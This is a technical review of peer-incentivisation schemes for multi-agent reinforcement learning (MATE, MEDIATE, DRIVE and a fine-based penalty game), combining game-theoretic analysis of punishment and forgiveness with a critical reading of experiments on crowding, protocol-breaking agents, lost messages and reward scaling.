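At x = 1, such an agent would still do better by cooperating openly, which earns it 1 point, than by defecting silently, which earns it 0. So the rewards can deter silent defection even though the penalty can't. If the agent never sends requests, it misses out on the rewards for accepting too. It then gets R + x for cooperating with a cooperator and T for defecting against one. Both are 0 at x = 1, so it has no reason to prefer either.

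Phan and colleagues identify two other ways to avoid the penalty. An agent can leave the protocol and train only on its environmental reward, or it can send requests as usual but ignore the responses when it trains. The second is hard for others to notice because the agent's messages look normal and the change is inside its training code. When agents have separate owners, each owner controls that code.

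### Fines that go to the penaliser

In the penalty game from *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), an agent can penalise its partner without a request from the partner. Each agent chooses at the same time whether to cooperate or defect and which of its partner's actions, if any, to penalise. If the partner takes that action, the penalty is subtracted from the partner's reward and added to the penaliser's.

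This payment gives agents a reason to punish, which is meant to solve second-order free-riding. It also keeps the total reward constant, whereas the ordinary punishment modelled in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* reduces it.

Schmid and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and P = 0. Suppose both agents always fine defection, and the fine is 2. A lone defector then gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the cooperator gets −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. The fine has swapped T and S:

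| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 1.5 |
| Defect | −0.5 | 0 |

If both defect, their fines cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Because the fine equals T − S, it exactly swaps the two agents' payoffs when only one defects, but any fine above 0.5 would make cooperating better. Unlike MATE's penalty, the fine addresses fear as well as greed, because the victim receives the money.

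The table depends on both agents fining defection, however, and nothing obliges them to. Fining is free, so an agent should always fine whatever it expects its partner to do. If the partner cooperates reliably, that means fining cooperation:

| The partner | Best reply | Payoff from the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and fines defection | Cooperate and fine cooperation | 3 |
| Cooperates and fines cooperation | Defect and fine cooperation | 3.5 |
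| Defects and fines cooperation | Defect and fine defection | 2 |
| Defects and fines defection | Cooperate and fine defection | 1.5 |

The best replies form a cycle. The two agents at the top of the table cooperate and fine defection, but either could raise its payoff from 1 to 3 by fining the other for cooperating. Schmid and colleagues also found cycles in the game and conclude that it has no stable equilibrium.

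The game does have an equilibrium in which agents choose at random. If an agent cooperated more than half the time, its partner would do best to fine cooperation, and the agent should then defect. If it cooperated less than half the time, its partner would do best to fine defection, and it should then cooperate. In equilibrium, therefore, each agent can only cooperate exactly half the time. The pair then earn an average of 1 point per round between them, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A larger fine would change how often the agents fine each action, but not how often they cooperate or how much they earn.

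One-shot game theory therefore predicts that the fine will get the agents halfway to full cooperation. In simulations by Schmid and colleagues, learning agents cooperated more than this. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents explored less as training went on and so stopped discovering profitable deviations.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* calls it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishing directly pays the punisher. That is too sweeping, since courts often order a wrongdoer to compensate the victim. But a court can enforce its decision and is supposed to check that the defendant did something wrong, whereas the simulation in the penalty game takes the money automatically and allows agents to be fined even for cooperating.

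### The exchange of reward differences in DRIVE

DRIVE, short for Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange, also swaps T and S, but nobody has to choose a fine or decide which actions deserve one. An agent first runs MATE's forward-looking check. If the result is zero or more, it sends each neighbour a request containing its latest reward. The neighbour replies with a difference:

Δ = (neighbour's average reward in this epoch) − (requester's latest reward)

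An epoch is the batch of play between two training updates. The requester adds Δ to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts Δ from its own. With several neighbours, the requester adds the lowest Δ it receives, and a neighbour that gets several requests subtracts the lowest Δ it sends.

Suppose agent 1 has defected against a cooperating agent 2 throughout the epoch. Agent 1's latest reward is T and agent 2's average reward is S, so Δ is S − T. Agent 1 trains on T + (S − T) = S, and agent 2 trains on S − (S − T) = T. If both cooperate or both defect, they earn the same, so Δ is zero and their rewards don't change. An agent therefore trains on R or T if it cooperates, and on S or P if it defects.

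Altmann and colleagues conclude that DRIVE makes cooperation a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. This holds in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because R is always greater than S and T is always greater than P. They extend the result to networks in which every linked pair plays its own Prisoner's Dilemma and runs DRIVE separately. They do not claim that learning agents will necessarily end up cooperating.

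The theorem assumes that both agents follow the protocol truthfully and at the same time, that the defector passes the check and the victim fails it, and that the victim's average has fallen all the way to S. If the average has not fallen that far, the penalty can be much smaller. Suppose that two agents with the standard payoffs cooperate for 99 rounds, and then agent 1 defects once. Agent 2's average drops only from −1 to −1.02. Agent 1 therefore trains on −1.02 for that round, just 0.02 less than if it had cooperated, and agent 2 trains on −1.98 rather than the 0 (T) that a full swap would give it. The penalty approaches the full swap only if agent 1 keeps defecting for most of the epoch.

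### When the environment's rewards change

The second main result is that DRIVE does not need retuning when the scale of rewards changes. Altmann and colleagues consider changes of the form

r′ = c · r + b

where c is positive and both numbers may differ from one epoch to the next. The order T > R > P > S survives any such change. Since DRIVE only swaps T and S, cooperation remains dominant. If the standard payoffs triple, an agent gets −3 or 0 by cooperating and −9 or −6 by defecting. In MATE, the same change brought fear back.

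For larger games, Altmann and colleagues prove only that shifting the rewards by b and scaling them by c does not change how well DRIVE works, provided the agents also rescale their returns in each epoch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They do not prove how well DRIVE works in these games. The shift b cancels out of every Δ, and the scale c multiplies it, so the reward on which an agent trains undergoes the same change as the reward from the environment. Rescaling the returns then removes that change from the agents' training updates.

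The proof leaves out the check that determines which agents send requests. That check compares an agent's latest reward with predictions the agent learned in earlier epochs, possibly on a different scale. After a sudden change, agents might send too many or too few requests until their predictions adjust.

The theorem also requires all agents to undergo the same change. A shift in market demand might affect everyone in the same way, but a worn sensor usually distorts only one agent's rewards. The theorem doesn't cover that case or nonlinear changes, such as when a sensor cuts off values above some maximum.

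### Unequal earnings without exploitation

Altmann and colleagues say that DRIVE sustains cooperation "without conflating legitimate variance with exploitative behavior". They argue that because each neighbour reports its average reward, a single bad round does not make it look exploited.

The average protects a requester from its neighbour's bad luck, but the requester still loses points when it has a lucky round itself. Suppose two agents both average 4 points per round, and one of them earns 10 in a round. If it sends a request for that round, it receives a Δ of 4 − 10 = −6, so it trains on 4 instead of 10. The other agent gains 6 points without doing anything.

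Lasting differences in reward are a bigger problem. Imagine two agents that work in separate fields and cannot affect each other. Agent 1 earns 10 per round because its field is better, and agent 2 earns 4. Once the predictions have settled, agent 1 passes the check and agent 2 does not, because agent 2's predictions now include the extra reward it receives. DRIVE then trains agent 1 on a reward of 4 and agent 2 on a reward of 10, as it would if they were a defector and its victim.

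Rescaling the returns would make the lower reward itself harmless. But agent 1 would also train on 4 if it earned only 5, so it has no incentive to earn more than 5. In effect, each agent trains on what the other earns, which works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent determines much of its partner's payoff, but badly when an agent's actions mainly affect itself.

Larger groups can make this worse, because each requester uses the lowest Δ it receives. If ten agents that earn 10 each share a neighbourhood with one that earns 0, the ten all train on 0 and the other trains on 10. The group's total reward falls from 100 to 10, even though no agent has harmed another.

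DRIVE uses only rewards, so it does not distinguish exploitation from other causes of inequality, which can produce the same pair of rewards. This weakness is hard to see in the standard test games because they give all agents the same abilities and opportunities, so a lasting gap in earnings often comes from one agent taking advantage of another. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes similar agents.

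### Silence and false reports in DRIVE

Like MATE, DRIVE is vulnerable to missing messages. In Altmann and colleagues' analysis of the two-agent game, a defector that sends no request keeps T and its victim keeps S. The same happens if the victim's reply is lost.

In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that goes silent gives up no benefits of reciprocity, although the DRIVE paper argues that losing them still makes silence a poor strategy. When both agents cooperate, every Δ is zero, so a request brings nothing. An agent that goes silent when it defects gets T instead of R. In MATE, the extra tokens for open cooperation could outweigh that gain, but DRIVE has no equivalent.

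Larger groups are less vulnerable to a missing reply. Because the requester uses the lowest Δ, one honest victim is enough to penalise it, even if all its other neighbours stay silent. From this, Altmann and colleagues derive that defectors across the network face penalties exactly when the agents that follow the protocol form a dominating set, meaning that every agent outside the set has a neighbour inside it.

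That condition is slightly too weak, because every agent needs an honest neighbour, including the honest agents themselves. In a network where one central agent is linked to four others, which aren't linked to each other, the central agent alone is a dominating set because it neighbours all the others. If it is the only honest agent, it can penalise the other four, but nobody can penalise it. Altmann and colleagues' formula does require every agent to have an honest neighbour, but they then use the size of the smallest ordinary dominating set to calculate how many dishonest agents a network can tolerate. For this network, that gives four out of five, but the correct number is three.

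An honest neighbour also has to earn less than the defector, or its Δ will not be negative. If an agent takes from a victim outside its neighbourhood and all its neighbours earn more than it does, DRIVE rewards it. The result applies only to defectors that send requests. Altmann and colleagues accept that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that defects and stays silent.

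False replies are more dangerous than missing ones. Because one victim's report is enough to penalise a defector, one false report is enough to penalise a cooperator. Suppose an agent earns −1 from mutual cooperation, and three of its neighbours truthfully report a Δ of 0. If a fourth falsely reports −5, the agent trains on −6. A neighbour could teach the agent to avoid actions that go against the neighbour's interests by lying only after those actions.

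Altmann and colleagues call this a limitation but say that other peer-incentivisation schemes are just as vulnerable. MATE is less vulnerable in one respect, because a false rejection replaces a response of +x with −x, so the requester loses at most 2x, however many neighbours lie. DRIVE can adapt to changing rewards because it has no fixed token, but this also means there is no limit on how much an agent can lose from a false report.

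## Retaliation, mistakes and the cost of punishing in game theory

MATE, the penalty game and DRIVE each add a way for agents to punish each other to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who meet repeatedly can already do this by defecting. Game theorists have worked out when the threat of defection sustains cooperation, and how mistakes or a shortage of willing punishers can undo that cooperation.

### Why the threat works

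The harshest version of the threat is the grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects in every later round. Suppose both players use it. A player that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A player that defects gets T once and P in every round after that, for a total of T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

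γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs (R = −1, T = 0, S = −3, P = −2), the threshold discount factor is 1/2. Foerster and colleagues used 0.96, at which cooperating forever is worth −25 and defecting −48.

Carrying out this threat requires no sacrifice, because once both players defect in every round, neither can gain by returning to cooperation alone. But if a penalty lowers the punisher's own payoff, the punisher would be better off letting the offence pass.

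Tit-for-tat is milder, since it goes back to cooperating as soon as the partner does. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found it the most successful strategy in a computer tournament of the repeated game, and Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, worked out when it is stable. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns the same as defecting against the grim trigger, so the threshold above still applies. A player could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns T and then S instead of R twice. This is no better than steady cooperation if γ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is again 1/2 with the standard payoffs, so in this game tit-for-tat deters defection as well as the grim trigger does.

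### What a mistake does

These calculations assume that nobody defects by accident. If each move has even a small chance of error, the first mistake permanently ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players.

Two tit-for-tat players do only slightly better. If player 1 defects by accident, player 2 copies the defection in the next round, while player 1 copies player 2's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or start mutual defection. A mistake during mutual defection sets them taking turns again. In the long run, they spend a quarter of the time in mutual cooperation, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player cooperates half the time and averages −1.5 per round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss.

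The result does not depend on how rare the slips are, because rarer slips delay the recovery as much as the damage. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that any level of noise, however low, drastically reduces tit-for-tat's performance. Rare slips matter less in short games, which may end before one occurs. If each player gets one move in a hundred wrong, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average.

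Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) held a tournament with noise, and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Strategies that cooperated more than their partners did well.

### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability f after the partner defects. Forgiving too often would invite exploitation, so f has an upper limit.

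Consider a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating. It gains T − R in the first round. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − f and then gets S instead of R. If the future counts as much as the present, the defection does not pay as long as

T − R ≤ (1 − f)(R − S)

A partner that always defects gets T when forgiven and P otherwise, and this average must not exceed R. Together the two conditions give the highest safe rate of forgiveness:

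f = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Both terms equal 1/2 with the standard payoffs, so a player can forgive every other defection. With γ at 0.96, the limit falls to about 0.48.

Much less forgiveness than that is enough to repair most of the damage. The table assumes that one move in a hundred goes wrong and that both players use the same strategy. A deliberate defection gains 1 point, and the last column gives the expected loss that follows, ignoring discounting and further errors.

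| Chance of forgiving a defection | How often each player cooperates | Loss from defecting once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 0.4 |

The philosopher Patrick Grim describes a simulation by Nowak and Sigmund (1992) in which strategies competed in a population with random errors. Generous tit-for-tat, rather than tit-for-tat itself, eventually prevailed.

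Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out that generosity also has limits, because players who always cooperate can spread among generous ones, and defectors can then exploit them. They also distinguish mistakes a player notices from those it doesn't. A player that knows it defected by mistake can restore cooperation by accepting one round of retaliation without hitting back, but a player that believes it cooperated will see the retaliation as unprovoked.

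Boyd and Mathew studied mistakes that the offender is unaware of, in a game where a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3. Players need more forgiveness when errors are common, but the highest safe rate of forgiveness fell from about 0.6 when errors were rare to less than 0.4 when they were common. Frequent errors weaken the link between what a player does and how its partner responds, so cooperating brings less in return.

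Their own solution is for a player that thinks its partner has broken the rules to ask an arbitrator what happened. If the arbitrator agrees, the partner must cooperate in the next round while the accuser defects. If not, the accuser must accept a defection instead. Either way, both players know who owes whom, and the dispute ends after one round. When errors were frequent, the arbitrator had to be right about 80% of the time for the strategy to resist defectors. MATE and DRIVE have no arbitrator, so two agents can easily disagree about whether something has gone wrong.

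### Strength and accuracy

Tit-for-tat answers defection with defection, which looks like a new offence, so a single error can set off repeated retaliation. A separate penalty, deducted from the partner's reward, can avoid this because it leaves both agents free to cooperate in the next round.

Errors still have a price. Suppose a penalty of size y hits a defector with probability d and a cooperator, by mistake, with probability m. Against a cooperating partner, cooperating pays if R − my ≥ T − dy, so the penalty has to satisfy

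y ≥ (T − R)/(d − m)

If penalties hit 90% of defections and 10% of cooperative acts, the penalty y must be at least 1.25, and each cooperator loses an eighth of a point per round on average. If the rates are 60% and 40%, y must be at least 5 and each cooperator loses 2 points. Mutual cooperation then yields −3, which is worse than mutual defection without penalties. A larger penalty can still deter defection when it is poorly targeted, but it can also take more from cooperators than they gain by cooperating.

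Players who are punished may also punish in return. When Wolff allowed this in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, punishment could still raise the level of cooperation, but it could not stabilise full cooperation if random changes of strategy kept occurring.

### Who pays for punishing

Second-order free-riding also undermines costly punishment in groups. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow et al., 2015) describes how cooperators who leave the punishing to others gradually displace the punishers, after which nothing protects the group from defectors.

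Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, observe that the punishers' disadvantage shrinks as defectors become rare, since there is less to punish, although occasional mistakes keep it slightly above zero. A cooperator's disadvantage relative to a defector doesn't shrink in this way. Boyd and colleagues argue that competition between groups can outweigh the punishers' small disadvantage even where that competition could not sustain cooperation directly.

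Others have looked for ways a group can bear the burden of punishing. An institution could do it, but somebody has to fund the institution. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but it would then need to punish those who fail to do that, and so on indefinitely. Henrich and Boyd (2001) propose that people tend to copy the majority. What a member gains by not punishing shrinks at each further level of punishment, so at some level even a weak tendency to conform outweighs it.

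Punishers can also wait for help, because one who acts alone among many defectors suffers large payoff losses and soon disappears. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, therefore modelled punishers who first signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others join in.

Punishing may also benefit the punisher directly. Krasnow and colleagues argue that a modest punishment can turn a free-rider into a contributor whose later work benefits the punisher too. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) let cooperators shut free-riders out of the shared benefit, which leaves fewer people to share it. Exclusion can spread even if it lowers the excluder's payoff and sometimes fails. The time-out beam in Harvest and the fines in Schmid and colleagues' penalty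 game can also benefit the punisher.

Henrich and Boyd cite a result by Boyd and Richerson (1992) that punishment that leaves the punisher better off can spread at first, but never beyond a modest frequency.

### Reward, punishment and reputation

A reputation for punishing can also benefit the punisher, because others exploit a known punisher less. *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) uses this idea to compare punishment with reward. In its model, each player decides whether to give its partner a gift. In the main example, the giver loses 1 and the partner gains 3. Each player can then fine a partner that gave nothing, in which case the punisher loses 1 and the partner loses 2. Players meet at random in a large population and tend to switch to strategies that earn more.

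When everyone gives and everyone is prepared to punish, nobody is fined, so a player that would never punish earns as much as the rest. The share of such players therefore drifts up and down by chance. Once fewer than half the population would punish, the expected fine is below 1, the cost of the gift. Players then stop giving, and the population ends up with neither gifts nor punishment.

Reputation stops the drift. If givers have a 10% chance of discovering that a partner won't punish and withholding the gift, a player who won't punish earns 0.3 points less per encounter, even when everyone else gives. Giving backed by punishment becomes stable, but so does universal defection, and the starting population determines which one takes over. If the only players are giving punishers and non-punishing defectors, the punishers need an initial share of two thirds to take over. With a 10% chance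 that givers withhold from known non-punishers, and the same chance that defectors give to known punishers, they need about 56%. Even with reputation, a few punishers cannot establish cooperation in a population of defectors in this model.

Sigmund and colleagues then replaced the fine with a reward, in which the recipient of a gift pays 1 so that the giver receives 2. Giving again disappears without reputation, but when players have reputations, the population cycles between giving and not giving. When everyone gives and rewards, players save money by no longer rewarding, so giving becomes unprofitable and dies out. Among people who give nothing, a reputation for rewarding attracts the occasional gift, so rewarders spread and giving returns. Sun and colleagues' learning agents went through a similar cycle when each cut its payments to a partner that had become reliable.

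Sigmund and colleagues conclude that punishment promotes cooperation much better than reward. But their model favours punishment by letting players fine only those who gave nothing, whereas real people sometimes punish cooperators.

### Punishment can stabilise any rule

A group that punishes effectively may still enforce a bad rule. Boyd and Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They considered "moralistic" strategies, which follow a rule and punish anyone who breaks it or fails to punish those who do.

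If everyone else in the group is a moralist, a member obeys the rule when it would lose more from being punished for breaking it than from obeying. It also punishes others when it would lose more from being punished for failing to do so than from punishing them. Neither comparison includes the rule's effect on the group, so a rule to share the catch and a rule to burn half of it are equally stable if the punishments are severe enough.

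The argument assumes that members cannot leave. If they can, a rule that makes them worse off than outsiders will drive them away. But an agent in a shared market or on a shared network may have nowhere else to go.

The result suggests that compliance alone is not enough to judge a penalty scheme. Penalties that make agents reliably follow a pattern may have stabilised cooperation, or whatever else the agents were doing when the penalties took hold. In the penalty game, for instance, agents can fine cooperation as easily as defection.

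### Agents that learn by trial and error

The evolutionary models assume that successful strategies spread because others copy them, but the learning agents in the previous sections adjust to their own rewards. A MATE agent loses nothing by sending a penalty, so second-order free-riding does not arise. It probably would arise if designers made agents give up some reward to send a penalty, and the agents would have no reputation or urge to conform unless designers built these in.

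The theory of repeated games identifies strategies that are stable once both players use them, but it doesn't establish whether learners will find them. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners ended up defecting, although their discount factor was nearly twice the threshold above which grim trigger can sustain cooperation. A threat can deter a player that foresees the consequences, but a naive learner has to defect and experience the retaliation, usually many times, before it changes its behaviour.

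Learners also make "mistakes" on purpose, because they try random actions to find out which ones bring the most reward. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) trained an agent against a fixed grim-trigger player. The agent learned to play grim trigger itself when γ was above the threshold. But its first experimental defection made the partner defect permanently. The agent then got no more experience of a cooperating partner, so its estimates of the value of cooperation stayed inaccurate.

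Usui and Ueda let only one agent learn at a time. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) examines the harder case in which both learn at once, so neither faces a fixed strategy. In Bertrand and colleagues' proof, two such learners come to cooperate in stages. At first they always defect, and the poor results gradually lower their optimistic estimate of what defecting will bring. They then try cooperating after a round of mutual defection, and finally learn to keep cooperating once both have done so. The proof also requires small learning steps.

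Learners can cooperate without retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) simulated agents that could not remember previous rounds and so could not retaliate against a defection. When the gains from cooperation were large enough, the agents cooperated much of the time, in irregular cycles. Whenever defecting began to look better, both agents switched to it, its estimated value fell almost at once, and they went back to cooperating. A high rate of cooperation therefore doesn't prove that agents punish defectors. To test for punishment, a researcher has to make one agent defect and observe how the others respond.

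## Simulations with crowding, rule-breaking, lost messages and changing rewards

Phan and colleagues tested MATE by crowding more agents onto one field, letting an agent break the protocol, dropping messages and varying the size of the token. MATE agents mostly cooperated more than agents using rival schemes. Altmann and colleagues later compared MATE with DRIVE while rescaling the rewards during training, and DRIVE agents did best. Neither team tried removing the penalties for every agent while keeping the rest of the scheme, so it is hard to say how much of these results is due to penalties. The teams also overlap, since Altmann is an author of the MATE study and Phan of the DRIVE study.

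### Crowding

Phan and colleagues trained each method 20 times, with each run lasting 5,000 epochs of ten episodes. They compared MATE with naive learners, LIO and two of Lupu and Precup's gifting rules (the zero-sum rule and the replenishable budget). They tested two versions of MATE, one with the simple improvement check and one with the forward-looking check. In both versions, agents could reward and penalise each other with tokens worth 1.

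In Harvest, the researchers measured three things besides efficiency. Equality is highest when all agents earn the same. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents pick their apples, so it is low if they strip the field early. Peace is the average number of agents that are not sitting out after being tagged.

With six agents, the forward-looking version of MATE, LIO, both kinds of gifting and naive learning did about equally well on efficiency, sustainability and equality. Apples were plentiful and naive learners already shared the field well, so penalties could improve little.

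With twelve agents on the same field, LIO, gifting and naive learning improved at first and then slowly declined on every measure. Their agents tagged each other more, and each tried to harvest all the apples alone. Forward-looking MATE reached the highest efficiency, equality and sustainability and kept them until training ended, making it the only one of these schemes to produce stable cooperation.

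The simple version of MATE did badly, though its agents could impose the same penalties as in the forward-looking version. With twelve agents, it was the least efficient and least sustainable of the learning methods, and it divided the apples less equally than agents moving at random. Phan and colleagues blame its short-sighted check, which compares an agent's reward at each step with its average. Agents in Harvest go many steps without picking an apple, and their reward on those steps is below average even if their patch is in good condition. Simple MATE also ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as did gifting and naive learning, while forward-looking MATE cooperated about as much as LIO. Penalties were therefore not enough by themselves, and if they helped, they did so only when agents could judge their situation well.

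In Coin, forward-looking MATE was the most efficient method with two agents and with four, and its agents took the highest share of coins in their own colour. LIO came second, but its total reward in the two-agent game rose and then fell. Phan and colleagues suspect that one agent collected most of the coins and rewarded the other for keeping away. Gifting and naive learning did no better than random movement with two agents and worse with four.

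The experiments on MEDIATE, the version of MATE in which agents set their own token, are less flattering to the original. Altmann and colleagues trained each method eight times, and added a Coin game with six agents:

| | Own-colour coins, six-agent Coin | Efficiency in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, better variant for each game | 50% | 1232 |
| MATE | 39% | 1177 |
| LIO | 17% | 1192 |
| Gifting, replenishable budget | 16% | 1232 |
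| Gifting, zero-sum | 16% | 1230 |
| Naive learning | 16% | 1220 |

In the six-agent game, an agent that ignored colour would take its own colour about 17% of the time, so by that baseline only MATE and MEDIATE achieved much. MATE agents started well but then got worse, a pattern that Phan and colleagues associate with schemes that lack penalties, although MATE has them. A token of 1 was probably too small for six agents.

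In Harvest, MATE scored slightly below naive learning, and their margins of error (±20 points for MATE and ±25 for naive learning) just overlap. MATE's advantage in the crowded field therefore doesn't appear in every set of Harvest runs.

### An agent that breaks the protocol

In Phan and colleagues' next experiment, one agent in each run broke the rules while all the others followed them. That agent went silent, ignored responses, or left the protocol altogether. The first two are the ways to escape a MATE penalty described earlier.

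| What the agent does | What it trains on | Result in four-agent Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the protocol | Rewards from the game | Least cooperation of the three |
| Sends no requests | Rewards from the game and others' tokens | Less efficient than LIO, but more own-colour coins |
| Ignores responses | Rewards from the game and others' tokens | Slightly more efficient than LIO, and more own-colour coins |

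All three kinds of rule-breaking reduced cooperation in four-agent Coin, though agents still cooperated more than naive learners did. In twelve-agent Harvest, none of them made a noticeable difference.

Phan and colleagues take the losses in Coin as a sign that penalties matter, because each rule-breaker avoids penalties. However, an agent that gets no responses, or ignores them, also misses the rewards for accepted tokens. In the last two rows, the rule-breaker trains on the same sum, so its own incentives are the same. But an agent that ignores responses still sends its partners tokens when it does well, while an agent that makes no requests does not. The group cooperated more when those tokens kept coming, so at least part of the damage came from missing rewards rather than missing penalties.

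They explain the difference between the two games by how far messages travel. In Coin, every agent exchanges tokens with every other, so one rule-breaker affects the whole group. In Harvest, agents exchange tokens only with those in view, so the damage stays local. This is plausible, but the games differ in other ways. The rule-breaker is a quarter of the group in Coin and a twelfth of it in Harvest. It can also make another agent lose two points with a single move in Coin, whereas overpicking in Harvest gradually harms everyone nearby. Running Coin with short-range messages, or Harvest with messages to all, would show whether message range explains the difference.

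The Harvest result also complicates the case for penalties. MATE most clearly outlasted the reward-only schemes in Harvest with twelve agents, yet an agent that could not be penalised did no visible harm there. One such agent among twelve is a mild test, and a run with four or six such agents would be more informative.

The rule-breaker in these experiments also learned alongside the others, so the runs measure whether cooperation can form around an agent that has never followed the protocol. They do not test an agent that follows the protocol until the others rely on it and then stops, which is closer to what a self-interested owner might do.

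Agents can break the rules by manipulating incentives as well as by avoiding penalties. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that an agent that manipulates the incentives passed between simulated robots can help or harm the group's performance. An extended version (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that such manipulation can disrupt cooperation. The robots used incentive schemes other than MATE or DRIVE, so the results are a general warning about trusting incentive messages.

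### Lost messages

A MATE penalty works only if a request gets through and then a response does. Phan and colleagues let each step of sending or receiving a message fail with the same probability, which they set at 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80%. If the failures are independent, the chance that a message gets through falls quickly:

| Failure rate per step | Requests that arrive | Responses that arrive |
|---|---|---|
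| 10% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 64% | 41% |
| 40% | 36% | 13% |
| 80% | 4% | 0.16% |

Phan and colleagues write that MATE maintains its superior level of cooperation "even when communication fails with a probability of 80%". This is true only in comparison with the other methods. In four-agent Coin, MATE's performance declined from a failure rate of 10% onwards. In twelve-agent Harvest, it held up well until 40% but dropped sharply at 80%. At that rate it was still ahead of LIO and naive learning on most measures, but it divided the apples less equally than random agents did.

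Lost messages also reduced LIO's performance. In Coin, its efficiency fell below that of random movement at a failure rate of 80%, while MATE's average never went below zero. In Harvest, LIO's cooperation declined slightly as failures increased. Each LIO agent in these runs had to exchange messages with the whole group, whereas a MATE agent in Harvest needed to exchange them only with its neighbours.

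MATE did surprisingly well in Coin at 80%. Its agents still took coins of their own colour at least half the time, compared with roughly 30% for LIO, less than that for naive learners and a quarter for a random agent. Penalties can hardly explain this, because an agent would receive a response in only about one step out of 200 even if all three partners answered every request. Rewards are the more likely cause, since an agent would receive at least one token as a request in up to 12% of steps.

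This doesn't quite work either. A token worth 1 that arrives in 12% of steps is worth 0.12 points per step on average. When Phan and colleagues lowered the token to 0.25 and let every message through, the agents in Coin did worse than random. A weaker average incentive seems to have produced more cooperation than a stronger one, and neither the payoff arithmetic nor the researchers' account explains why. The result would be worth repeating before anyone relies on it as evidence of robustness.

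### The size of the token

In most of these runs the token was worth 1, the same as a coin or an apple. Phan and colleagues also tried values of 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4.

Only a token of 1 worked well in four-agent Coin. With any other value, the group was less efficient than LIO and even random agents, though it was more efficient than naive learners at every value. If the token was too small, agents took each other's coins much as naive learners do. If it was too large, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move aside and let it collect the coins.

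In Coin, an agent loses 2 points when another agent takes its coin. A token of 2 covers this loss, so it can serve as a bribe, and the victim may accept it and send back a reward. With a token of 1, the victim would normally penalise the thief.

A wider range of token values worked in Harvest, where tokens of 0.5, 1 and 2 all led to more cooperation than the rival schemes. With a token of 0.25, agents could not compensate each other for leaving apples on the tree, so they picked greedily. With a token of 4, agents that could see each other earned more by exchanging tokens than by picking apples, so many stopped harvesting. Agents with nobody in view couldn't collect tokens and picked as many apples as they could, which made earnings very unequal.

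In Harvest, cooperation did not decline over time with any of these token values, but a value of 0.25 left the group less efficient and less sustainable than LIO did. Stable cooperation alone is therefore a weak reason to choose a scheme.

Altmann and colleagues did the same for MEDIATE, testing eleven token values from 0 to 8 in Coin games with two, four and six agents. Again, every token above zero produced more cooperation than naive learning. A value of 1 worked well in all three games, but as the number of agents grew, 1.5 worked better and the range of suitable values narrowed. The best token value therefore depends on group size as well as payoffs, and the two-player formula for the minimum token value does not account for group size.

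They also gave two agents different tokens. Pairs cooperated most when both agents used a token of 1 or both used 2. Pairs with one of each cooperated less, and wider gaps reduced cooperation further. The agent with the larger token influenced its partner more than its partner influenced it, which would give separate owners a motive to create such a gap.

In one test, the researchers scaled down all the rewards in two-agent Coin from the start and kept the scale fixed. Agents with a fixed token of 1 took coins of their own colour 69% of the time. The figure was 93% or 97%, depending on the variant, for agents that set the token through MEDIATE, and 50% for naive learners.

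### Changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues went further and kept changing the scale during training. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two-agent and four-agent Coin, and twelve-agent Harvest. In every epoch, they multiplied all agents' rewards by the same number, according to one of four schedules:

| Schedule | The multiplier over 4,000 epochs | What it could represent |
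|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | Rises from 1 to 5 | Growing demands on a system |
| Exponential decay | Falls from 1 to 0.02 | A wearing sensor |
| Steps | Starts at 10 and gains 1 every 1,000 epochs | A move from simulation to the real world |
| Damped wave | Falls from 1 to 0, then returns to lower and lower peaks | Irregular human feedback |

The damped wave reaches zero around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927, with peaks of about 0.6 and 0.2 in between. It also adds a tiny constant to every reward.

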